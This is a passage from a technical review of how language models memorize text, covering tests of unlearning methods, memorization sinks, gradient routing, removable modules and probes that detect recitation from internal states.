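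A smaller change to the activations is enough when its direction is chosen to reduce recall. Hakimi and colleagues took the difference between OLMo-7B's average activations on memorized prefixes and on Wikipedia passages, and subtracted half of it at one late layer. This left 28% of their passages recoverable, nearly as few as rewriting five output vectors did, although it produced more repetitive text. The weights never changed, so recall can fall this far without any memorized content being removed.

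### Varying the prompt

Huang and colleagues tested whether three earlier methods had actually removed the memorized text they appeared to remove. They used GPT-Neo 125M and passages for which the model, given 50 tokens, could reproduce the next 50. Gradient ascent trains the model to make a passage less likely. Sparse fine-tuning, developed by Stoehr and colleagues, does the same but changes only a small share of the weights. Neuron pruning switches off neurons selected by a localization method.

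For each passage, the researchers generated about 1,000 variants of the prompt. Some cut off its beginning or extended it by up to 20 tokens into the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one. After gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the model could still recite 22% of passages in full with the original prompt and 56% with the best variant. Pruning held up better. The longest stretch the model recited correctly averaged 4 tokens with the original prompt, 14 with shortened or extended prompts, and 11 with reworded ones. But the pruned model often responded to the variants with repetitive text, so part of its resistance came from damage to its ability to write.

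Taking the maximum over 1,000 prompts will always make removal look less successful than a single attempt would, and some of the prompt variants contained the first words of the answer. Even a model that had never seen the passage would continue a few more tokens correctly. But it would be very unlikely to produce 50 in a row, so the rise from 22% to 56% is good evidence that the first two methods had left much of the text in place. The pruning results are harder to interpret because the extra 7 to 10 tokens could come from remaining memory or from ordinary guessing. Telling these apart would require a control model without the memory.

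### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of storage

Researchers often support a claim about where a memory is stored by editing that location and checking that the model's behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues questioned this approach in a study of facts in GPT-J. Their main experiment used ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME came within a few percentage points of complete success at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where activation patching had found little information about the fact.

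The lack of a correlation may be because edits succeeded almost everywhere, which left little variation for location to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore varied both the method and the goal. In one version, they tried to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer, which is closer to what a privacy engineer wants. In others, they strengthened the fact, or made the model give the right answer even when noise obscured the subject of the question. Success varied more in these tests, and the choice of layer explained more than half of the variation on average. The location that patching had identified for the particular fact explained at most another 3.2%.

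Their explanation is that an edit can make one layer's contribution large enough to override what several other layers have added. OLMo-7B shows the same effect for memorized passages. Rewriting the output vectors of some neurons stopped recall, even though recall mostly didn't need those neurons.

A failed removal is also weak evidence about where the text is stored, because a part that holds the text may have a backup, as neuron A does in the green-door example. A successful removal shows that a part can influence the output, and a failed one shows that the model can produce the text without it, but neither shows which weights contain the text.

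### What stronger evidence would require

Someone who claims to have cut out a memory would need to show four things:

- The text stays unavailable under many prompts, including reworded and shifted ones, and in random samples as well as the most probable output.
- The model keeps its other abilities, including on texts that resemble the removed one or use the same words.
- The text does not come back unusually fast when the model trains again. If a little training on half of the removed passages also restores the other half, the model had probably only lost access to them.
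- Removing the same number of random parts does not have a similar effect.

A model that never saw the text makes all of these comparisons easier and also shows how much forgetting is enough. If an edit makes a passage less likely than it is under that model, the edit has added something new, as the rewritten output vectors do.

The Hubble models provide such a reference. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion weights. One model in each pair was trained only on web text, and the other on nearly the same text with added book passages, invented biographies and test questions, each inserted a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256.

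The researchers tested unlearning on the larger model, using texts it had seen 256 times. They tried to make it forget half of these texts and keep the other half, which came from the same source. Ideally, the model would treat the first half as the untouched reference model does and remain unchanged on everything else. None of the three methods came close. All three also weakened the model's memory of the second half and changed its performance on similar texts that neither model had seen. The general pattern was the same when the researchers used the second half as examples of what to preserve during unlearning, and two of the methods did worse.

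All three methods work by further training, so the result doesn't show how well removing neurons would work. Wei and colleagues suggest that the biographies could help test whether particular weights hold particular knowledge, and the models already provide most of what a test of neuron removal needs. The biographies come with prompts that range from a nearly complete text to a name alone, although the unlearning test used only the fullest version. One could select neurons for half of the biographies, switch them off, and compare the edited model with the reference model and with a model that has lost the same number of random neurons. The last step would be to train the edited and reference models on some of the removed people. Many of the details in each biography are random, so this training should reveal little about the rest. If the edited model then recovered the other people's details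 and the reference model did not, removing the neurons had only blocked access to those details.

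## Can training decide where memorization goes?

Training can direct much of what a network memorizes into neurons that researchers chose in advance. Switching those neurons off after training removes most of the memorized content, and in one image classifier it removed almost all of it. This was harder to do in language models, because the first designs either weakened the model or left it dependent on the neurons that researchers meant to remove.

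### Neurons tied to single images

Ordinary dropout switches off a random set of neurons at each training step. Maini and colleagues' example-tied dropout instead fixes the set for each image. A share of the neurons (or channels) in every layer stays on for all images. Each image also gets a small fixed set of the remaining neurons, which are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, all these image-specific neurons stay off.

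They trained ResNet-9 in this way on three datasets in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after switching off the image-specific neurons. For mislabelled images, an answer counts as correct if it matches the wrong label used in training.

| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Clean training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
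| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The 3.1% for CIFAR-10 is close to what we would expect from a network with no memory of the wrong labels, which would still match some of them by accident. If such a network misclassified 17.3% of images, as the actual network does with new images, and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would match the wrong label 1.9% of the time.

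Most of the clean images that the network lost were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Feldman and Zhang found that networks have to memorize these kinds of image. The method therefore removes useful memorization along with memorization of the random labels. Accuracy on new images still rose, presumably because memorizing the random labels had reduced it more than memorizing the unusual images had raised it.

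Limiting the number of active neurons does not have this effect by itself. A network with ordinary dropout and a network with only 40% of its weights both learned at least 99.5% of the wrong labels. When Maini and colleagues raised the general part's share of the neurons from 10% to 60%, accuracy on clean images after removal rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, but the network also kept more of the wrong labels (6.9% instead of 2.8%).

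The method did not carry over to text. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' comparison, it ruined the small Wikipedia model.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave all neurons on and control which of them can learn from each piece of data. For a layer with output a, they choose a mask m and compute

a′ = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The two terms add up to a, so the mask doesn't change the model's output. Where m is 0, no gradient flows back through that part of the output, so the weights that produce it don't change in response to this piece of data.

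Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, route text on one subject to them during training, and then delete those neurons to remove the subject. A little further training on ordinary text repairs the damage caused by the deletion. They also tried a version without added neurons in a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers.

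Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology texts by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by 1.94, so the model had evidently come to use them for ordinary text too. After 32 training steps on web text and a short attempt to reteach virology from two examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology (a 20% rise in perplexity), compared with 0.03 on web text (3%). Some of the virology knowledge had therefore been in the deleted neurons.

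Routing a few tokens to one part of a network can also draw related content there, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They routed predictions of the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, and the same entry came to favour "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They suggest that a neuron that already helps with related text reduces the error there, leaving other neurons less to learn. Absorption is useful for removing a whole subject when only some of the texts have labels. It could be a disadvantage for removing a single memorized passage, because the chosen neurons may also store content from similar texts that the model should keep.

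### Why strict separation weakened the model

In the study that introduced memorization sinks, Ghosal and colleagues first tried a stricter form of gradient routing on TinyStories data with 100 repeated stories. Training on the repeated stories updated only a group of memorization neurons, and training on all other stories updated only the general neurons.

Even with its memorization neurons on, the resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model. The general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, although those stories also teach grammar and vocabulary. Switching off the memorization neurons made the predictions even worse, and this damage grew as training went on.

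Ghosal and colleagues attribute the growing damage to co-adaptation. The masks control which weights change, but both groups of neurons still contribute to every output, so the general neurons learn to supply only what the others don't. Suppose the right output for an ordinary input is 5, and the memorization neurons add 2. The general neurons then learn to produce 3. Deleting the memorization neurons drops the output to 3, although the general neurons would have learned to produce 5 if trained alone.

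They also prove that this happens in a simple linear network. Suppose the network takes N training steps on other examples after it last updated the memory. Once the memory is gone, its output for an input x differs from that of a network that never saw the memorized example by at least

N · γ(1 − γ)ᴺ · c² · ‖x‖

where γ is the size of the training steps and c is the smallest similarity between any two training inputs. The theorem requires c to be above zero, so all inputs must have something in common. This lower limit grows for only about the first 1/γ steps and then shrinks, so the evidence that the damage keeps growing comes from the experiment.

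One remedy is to train the general part of the model to work without the removable part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set the removable part to zero while the model trains on text labelled as worth keeping. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and made biology removable, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for it. They set the removable part to zero for only a tenth of the non-biology text and trained all the weights as usual on the rest.

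After removal, the model needed 350 steps of further training to regain its knowledge of biology. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 50. Training the first model to the same general performance took about 5% more computation. But biology is a single broad subject, and reserving separate neurons for every memorized passage would require far too many neurons.

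### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the passages share a pool of neurons in different combinations:

1. Give every training sequence an identifier. In the larger experiments, this is a hash, a number computed from the text, so exact copies of a text get the same one.
2. In each feed-forward layer, keep 70% of the neurons on for all text. The other 30% form a pool of memorization neurons, called sinks.
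3. Use the identifier to select a pseudo-random 30% of the pool. A sequence gets the same selection every time it appears.
4. Train as usual with the shared neurons and the selected sinks on. Both groups learn from the sequence.
5. After training, switch off the whole pool.

The TinyStories model has 4,096 neurons per layer, so about 2,870 are shared and 1,230 are sinks. Each story uses about 370 sinks and has about 110 of them in common with any other story.

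The shared neurons now learn from the repeated stories too, and they can't come to rely on a particular sink because it is off for 70% of the stories. According to Ghosal and colleagues, the shared neurons also memorize the repeated stories at first, but training on other text then overwrites that memory. Sinks lose less of what they memorize because they are on less often.

In an invented example, a network trains on sequences A, B and C in turn. It has one shared neuron, which is on for every sequence, and four sinks. A uses sinks 1 and 2, B uses 2 and 3, and C uses 3 and 4. The network recalls A perfectly when the three neurons that are on for A contribute a total of 9. Each time A appears, training divides any shortfall equally among those three neurons. Each time B or C appears, every neuron that is on loses 1 from its contribution to recalling A, if it has any left.

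| Training step | Shared neuron | Sink 1 | Sink 2 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B, then C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| B, then C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| B, then C | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

By the end, the shared neuron has lost its part of the memory, and switching off the sinks removes the rest. If all three neurons were always on, each would alternate between 3 and 1, and the memory would stay evenly spread. Grammar behaves differently because A, B and C all reinforce it in the shared neuron.

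Something similar happened in a real model. When one story appeared every 40 training steps, an ordinary model kept forgetting part of it and relearning it. The model with sinks forgot and relearned less of it each time.

The supporting proof, for a simplified layer, compares how strongly each group of neurons favours the memorized next token:

shared neurons: γ[k(1 − c) − (N − k)εc]

sinks: γ[k(1 − c) − p(N − k)εc]

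Here k is the number of times the sequence appears in N training steps, ε is the similarity between its activations and those of other sequences, c is the probability the model gives the memorized token, and p is the share of sinks that are on. The paper states these as an upper limit for shared neurons and a lower limit for sinks, with slightly different values of c. With 100 appearances among 10,000 other sequences, ε = 0.5, c = 0.01 and p = 0.3, the results are 49γ for the shared neurons and 84γ for the sinks.

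The proof assumes that no other sequence has the same next token as the memorized one. In natural text, many sequences do, and some of them would strengthen the shared neurons' prediction of that token instead of weakening it. Common phrases in a memorized passage are therefore likely to stay in the shared neurons, which is harmless if the phrases really are common.

#### How much the sinks hold

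On TinyStories, the model with its sinks turned off predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Turning the sinks off raised its loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so some memorization remained. For example, if an unfamiliar story has a loss of 1.5 per token, a typical token has a probability of about 22%. At 66% of that loss, the probability is about 37%.

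Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, mostly on web text and other general material, plus 5,000 repeated TinyStories documents. In an ordinary model, the loss on these documents was about 200 times lower than on new stories. In models with sinks, the gap between the two losses was at most half as large when the pool was switched off. The models still benefited from the repetition, since they predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models trained on the same data.

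Closing half the gap leaves a lot of memorization. The researchers measured loss, not how much text the models could still recite. The larger model also trained on only 2 billion tokens, slightly more than one per weight, which is very little for a language model.

The method depends on turning on the same sinks each time a text appears. When repeated stories had a random identifier 10% of the time, the sinks still worked, but at 50% they held much less of the memorized content. Turning on 70% of the pool for each story also failed, probably because the sinks then lost nearly as much to overwriting as the shared neurons did.

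The need for consistent identifiers could be a serious problem in real training data. A hash changes completely when a single word changes, so the near-copies that Huang and colleagues found behind many memorized texts would use unrelated sinks but train the same shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs information about which texts are duplicates. They also say they had not tested it against deliberate attempts to extract the text or studied its effect on abilities that appear only in larger models.

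### A set of sinks for every article

A year later, the same three researchers, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, addressed some of these limits in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). They assigned sinks to sources, such as articles or books, so that someone can remove one source and keep the others. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were on for each article.

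To remove an article, they replaced its selection of sinks with that of the most similar other article. They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions and calculated the truth ratio, the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. They counted a fact as present in the model if the ratio was above 1.

The comparison with a model retrained without the target articles is more informative than anything in the earlier study. When the sinks changed, the model with sinks lost facts that the retrained model didn't know, but kept facts that the retrained model could infer or that other articles contained. Two standard unlearning methods damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as facts from the target articles. On four general benchmarks, the model with sinks averaged 56.0%, and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%.

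A second model was trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' sinks turned off, its loss on the books matched that of a model that had never seen them. An automated search for prompts that elicit the text worked no better on it than on the model that had never seen the books, and training on part of the books did not help it recover the rest any faster than the other model learned it. Removals done after ordinary training tend to fail these tests, and fewer than ten training steps were enough to undo removal by a standard unlearning method.

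However, the experiment is better evidence of knowledge of the books than of verbatim recall. Even with the sinks on, the model continued the first sentence with invented text about Hogwarts instead of the real words.

The memories also remain in the weights when someone stops using an article's sinks. Anyone with the weights and the article's title could generate the same selection of sinks again. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting those sinks to zero for permanent removal, but other articles use them too. Each article uses one-eightieth of the pool, so zeroing the sinks of 100 random articles would destroy about 72% of it. Permanently removing many articles would require a larger pool or less overlap between selections. A removal request also has to match a source that the developer defined before training, so removing a single paragraph would mean removing the whole article.

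### Removable modules and experts

Tests on larger models have mostly dealt with knowledge of particular subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to each feed-forward layer for every subject they may want to remove. Two features of their training address the problems that strict separation ran into. Text on a removable subject also updates the rest of the model part of the time, so less of the training signal is wasted. General text sometimes trains the model with a random module on and otherwise with all modules off, so the model learns to work either way.

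The compute ratio measures how much ability remains after a module is removed. It is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. In a small model trained on stories, removing the module for stories about deadlines left a ratio of 0.61 on those stories, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on them. Both ratios are well above zero because most of what helps to predict a story about deadlines also applies to other stories. The method gave results close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With both methods, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew.

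When half the training data lacked subject labels, removing the modules worked better than filtering, with ratios of 0.60 and 0.85. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption, which could also help with unlabelled near-copies of a memorized passage, but they did not test that. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extended gradient routing to models with 32 billion weights, but it studies behaviours rather than memorization and trains add-on modules for an existing model.

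Many current language models are mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers already contain many small, separate networks called experts. A router learns to send each token to a few of them. This does not give memorized texts their own experts. Ghosal and colleagues point to earlier findings that experts tend to specialize in simple features of syntax and often duplicate one another.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, use this structure to move hazardous knowledge in models after ordinary training. They copy the experts that the router uses more for hazardous texts than for other texts, and weaken the originals. In further training, hazardous texts update only the copies, while general texts update only the original experts, with the copies turned off. Additional penalties train the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts.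 Finally, the researchers delete the copies.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deletion lowered accuracy by 48.4 points on a test of hazardous biology and by less than 3 points on a general test. After clean-up, the model scored 32.4% on the biology test, and further training on 250 million tokens raised its score only to 42.8%. With the best competing method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

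Jin and colleagues had to clean up afterward, using a conventional unlearning method, because some of the knowledge had stayed in the original experts and in parts that the procedure never changed, such as attention. Their result shows that one can separate much of a model's knowledge of a subject after ordinary training, but only by training the model again. It doesn't show whether the same would work for verbatim text.

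### What this says about ordinary training

These experiments show that models can generalize without storing memorized content in shared neurons, at least up to about a billion weights. But they don't show that ordinary training keeps memorized content separate, because ordinary training doesn't tie a text to a fixed set of neurons.

Overwriting may still produce weak sinks in ordinary models. A typical input activates only some of a layer's neurons, so training should overwrite less of the memorized content in neurons that few texts activate. This would fit Merullo and colleagues' finding that memorized text relies more on directions that other text seldom uses. A neuron in an ordinary model is less protected than a sink, though, because training can change which texts activate it.

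One could test this by training an ordinary model on the TinyStories data and switching off its neurons one by one, beginning with those that the unrepeated stories activate least. If the model lost the repeated stories well before it got worse at predicting new ones, ordinary training would have partly separated memorized stories from general ability without any masks.

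## Can recitation be recognised from a model's internal states?

Small classifiers can often detect from a language model's internal states whether it is processing memorized text, and in one test on Pythia they did so almost perfectly. But memorized text tends to be formulaic, widely copied and easy to predict, and many of these classifiers may be detecting those traits instead of recall.

### How a probe works

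Researchers call such a classifier a probe. They collect texts that the model has memorized and texts that it hasn't, run the model on both, and save its internal states, such as the residual stream after layer 10. The simplest probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the saved state and p is the estimated probability that the text is memorized. Training adjusts only w and b, not the model's own weights. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. A common score for probes is the AUC, the probability that a random memorized example gets a higher p than a random non-memorized one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

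### A detector for single tokens

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied the 1-billion-weight Pythia model. Slonski started with 100 texts, including speeches, Bible passages and licences, that the model predicted with very high confidence, and paired each with a similar text that it had not memorized. Slonski then labelled 10,000 tokens from these texts by hand. A single feed-forward neuron in layer 10 separated the two groups with 99% accuracy. Slonski used one neuron from that layer to label two million tokens from a large general dataset and trained probes on those labels. The probes reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out tokens.

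That figure mainly shows that the probes could reproduce the neuron's output, since the neuron had supplied the labels. A better test compared memorized and new passages of the same kind, and accuracy stayed close to 100%. However, Slonski had chosen the neuron using pairs of the same kind, so the probe may do worse on unfamiliar types of text.

To look for errors, Slonski read 1,000 sequences that the probe had flagged as memorized even though the model predicted them poorly. About 79% were largely memorized, often templates with a few variable details. But 18% were disclaimers or calls to action ("Click here to…") that the model had not really memorized.

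The probe's score also doesn't always match the model's actual recall. When five memorized speeches preceded a new one, the average score for the new speech's opening rose from 0 to 25 out of 100 at the last layer, but the model's predictions hardly changed. Inserting full stops between all the words of a memorized speech made the model much worse at predicting the next word, but the probe still classified the speech as memorized. The probe seems to detect that a text looks memorized, whether or not the model can continue it.

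### Attention maps

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan and colleagues trained their classifiers on attention maps from Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Each map is a 64-by-64 grid showing how strongly each token in a sequence attends to each earlier one. The sequences came from the Pile and counted as memorized if Pythia could reproduce the last 32 tokens exactly when given the first 32. For each layer, the researchers merged the maps of all heads into one. They trained convolutional networks on 4,000 sequences per class and tested them on 2,000 others.

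Of the 54 divisions that Dentan and colleagues compared, the best had a lowest F1 score of 89.0%, against 64.7% for the division into Recite, Reconstruct and Recollect. It has three classes:

- Guess covers memorized sequences in which the prefix largely determines at least about half of the suffix, for example through repetition.
- Recall covers all other memorized sequences.
- The third class is text that the model has not memorized.

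Three classes are easier to tell apart than four, but the new division still scored higher after an adjustment for chance (83.6%, against 63.7% for the best division into four). Keeping the old Reconstruct class and merging the other two memorized classes scored 87.7%, so the broader definition of Guess adds little. Most of the improvement comes from no longer separating heavily copied text from rarely copied text. Dentan and colleagues conclude that copies are necessary for memorization, but that having many copies doesn't produce a different attention mechanism.

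They also traced which parts of the maps pushed the classifiers towards each class. For Guess, the lower layers mattered most, with a peak at layer 6, where attention linked parts of the suffix directly to the prefix. For Recall, the top layers mattered most, and the decisive attention was between a token and the few just before it. For text the model had not memorized, the middle layers mattered most.

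Dentan and colleagues use this to explain why some studies point to low layers and others to high ones. Stoehr and colleagues identified the rare-token head in a low layer, but Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the passages in that study were program code. Code has a strict syntax, so much of it may fall under Guess. Menta and colleagues bypassed attention in the top layers, which would interrupt Recall instead. But Eichin and colleagues left code out of their sample and still found that recall depended on the lower layers.

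The method would also miss a layer that all three classes need equally, because it only finds layers where the classes look different. Dentan and colleagues call their localization indirect and suggest checking it by switching off attention separately for each class.

### Directions for recall and reasoning

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* looks for a direction that separates questions requiring reasoning from questions requiring a remembered fact:

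r = average h for reasoning questions − average h for memory questions

Here h is the residual stream at the last token of the question. The study covers models from four families, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the questions in one benchmark from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning). The researchers classed every question in each of the other benchmarks as either memory or reasoning, with school mathematics, for example, classed as reasoning. The rank correlation between a question's position along r and GPT-4o's rating was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which the researchers had not used to compute r, fell near the boundary, as expected if they need both memory and reasoning. Pushing activations along r raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on one set of reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%.

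None of these labels shows whether the model has memorized a particular text. "What is the capital city of the USA?" counts as a memory question, although many training texts contain the answer. The direction may be useful for steering, but it does not detect verbatim recall.

The direction may not detect reasoning either. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, computed a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B from 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. It separated held-out questions of the two types with an AUC of 1.00, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 0.99, so one can't tell whether the direction represents reasoning or mathematical vocabulary.

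Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The direction computed from the new version separated the questions equally well, but its cosine similarity to the original model's direction averaged only 0.45. This could be a problem for methods such as the one in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), which computes a direction once and keeps it fixed throughout training. However, Nabi fitted a separate direction to each version, so the original model's direction may still work on the new version.

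### What else a probe might detect

The same problem affects probes trained to detect any text from the training data, whether or not the model can recite it. In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on each layer of Pythia and GPT-Neo models. In several of their datasets, the training texts are older than the texts outside the training data, so a probe can succeed by detecting topics or names from a certain period. The table compares AUC scores for their probes with those for simple heuristics that don't use the model.

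| Dataset | Probe | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 0.99 | 0.987 |
| Gutenberg (books) | 0.98 | 0.964 |
| Temporal wiki | 0.93 | 0.799 |
| Scientific preprints, one month | 0.93 | 0.684 |

The larger gaps in the last two rows could mean that the probes detect whether a text was in the training data, or that a language model is better than simple heuristics at dating a text. Results on text from the Pile, where there is no such difference in dates, favour the second explanation. In the setting with the most closely matched texts, the probes for Pythia-12B scored only 0.57 to 0.60 on six of seven sources. Even these scores may be too high, because they come from the best layer for each source, and the best of several dozen noisy scores will usually exceed 0.5.

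*Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) scores a text by how many activated neurons it shares with known training texts. A new text on a familiar subject could also score highly, since related texts tend to activate the same neurons.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tried to detect whether a model had trained on a document by comparing its internal states with and without the document in the prompt. Across nine models, the AUC on WikiMIA ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. It changed little when they chose new documents on topics similar to the old ones, so topic alone doesn't explain it. But the signal largely disappeared on Wikipedia text from the Pile. That result is ambiguous because the models' developers have not published their training data, which may include both sets of documents being compared.

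Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to correct for differences between the two sets of texts. The corrected test showed no sign of training exposure in Pythia, or in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One result looked significant (p = 0.0075) until Braun included the uncertainty in the correction, which raised p to 0.0745. An earlier probe had scored only 0.54 and 0.52 on questions that such a model had seen once or twice. But models rarely memorize a text after one or two exposures, so these low scores are weak evidence about text that a model can recite.

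#### Controls

To show that a probe detects recall, a researcher could use the following controls:

- Train the same probe on a model that never saw the memorized passages, such as the untouched model in a Hubble pair. If it can separate those passages from other text there too, it relies on traits of the text.
- Include widely copied texts that the model can't recite, and predictable texts that it has not memorized, such as number series. The probe should flag neither.
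- Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text.
- Test on kinds of text that were absent from the probe's training, and keep near-copies of a passage on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the probe may see one copy of a licence in training and another in the test.

Several of these studies also train a probe on shuffled labels. This shows whether the method finds differences where none exist, but it does not rule out real differences in style or predictability.

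The labels themselves need checking. A model can complete text that it never saw word for word, as Liu and colleagues found and *Train Once, Answer All* confirmed for OLMo-2-1B, so exact completion does not prove memorization. Confidence is no better as a label. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, instead compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text:

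ω = log p(token) in the model − log p(token) in the reference

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so ω is near zero there, but only a model that has memorized the sentence gives the digits a high probability. Scores from a pair of 2.8-billion-weight Pythia models predicted, with an AUC of 0.95, which tokens a 6.9-billion-weight model had learned from exposure. The model's confidence had an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance. Both AUCs evaluate ways of labelling tokens, not the accuracy of a probe.

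### False alarms

When recitation is rare, most of the outputs that even an accurate detector flags can be false positives. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are recited, and a probe flags 95% of those (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the rest (its specificity). Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are recited and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags are correct, or about 16%.

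This problem doesn't show up in tests where half or more of the text is memorized, like those of Slonski and of Dentan and colleagues. If a probe had 99.9% sensitivity and specificity on everyday text, about 91% of its flags would be correct. But Slonski's probe sometimes mistakenly flagged disclaimers and calls to action, which are common on the web.

Requiring two alarms in a row helps if errors on neighbouring tokens are independent. In the example, if each output is treated as a pair of tokens, this would raise the share of correct alarms to about 78%. But the errors may not be independent, because a disclaimer can set off the probe at every token. Zhang and colleagues tested single and double alarms with a probe that triggers a correction to the activations. In Pythia-2.8B, single alarms cut the share of passages recited from 66.5% to 14.2% and raised perplexity from 22.4 to 24.9. Double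 alarms cut the share to 17.5% and raised perplexity to 24.0. In a Qwen model trained on eight copies of personal records, single alarms lowered recitation from 100% to 84%, but double alarms had no effect.

### From a readable signal to a location

A successful probe shows that the model's state is different during recall, but not which weights hold the text. Layers pass on what earlier layers have added, so a probe at layer 10 can detect something that layer 3 retrieved. Suppose the green-door network had a fifth neuron that became active whenever the network gave its answer a high probability. A probe could detect recall from this neuron, even though training on the sentence never changed it and the network would still answer 7 without it. Similarly, Slonski found an entry in Pythia-1B's residual stream that tracks certainty and separates memorized text from most other text. Its correlation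 with the probability of the model's first choice is −0.7.

The signal can also be present in many layers at once. When Yu and colleagues left any one layer out of their detector, its AUC fell by less than 0.007. Replacing the last token's state at a single layer also made almost no difference. Adding noise to a block of early layers ruined the detector, but such noise would disrupt almost anything that later layers compute.

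Slonski then subtracted the probe's direction from the activations, using an automated search for strengths that would stop recall without affecting new text. The loss on memorized passages rose to the level of new ones. After "live in a" in Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, the model now preferred "house" to "nation". Slonski infers that the direction helps cause recall, which is plausible. But the weights had not changed, so the direction may only control access to the speech, as neuron R does for door codes. Zhang and colleagues use separate directions for recognizing a state and for changing the output, because the best direction for one may not be the best for the other.

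Comparing the internal states of twin models, such as those of Huang and colleagues, on the same planted passage could help narrow down where the passage is stored. If the twins' states first clearly differ at a given layer, the difference must come from weights in that layer or earlier ones. Later layers could still hold other parts of the passage.
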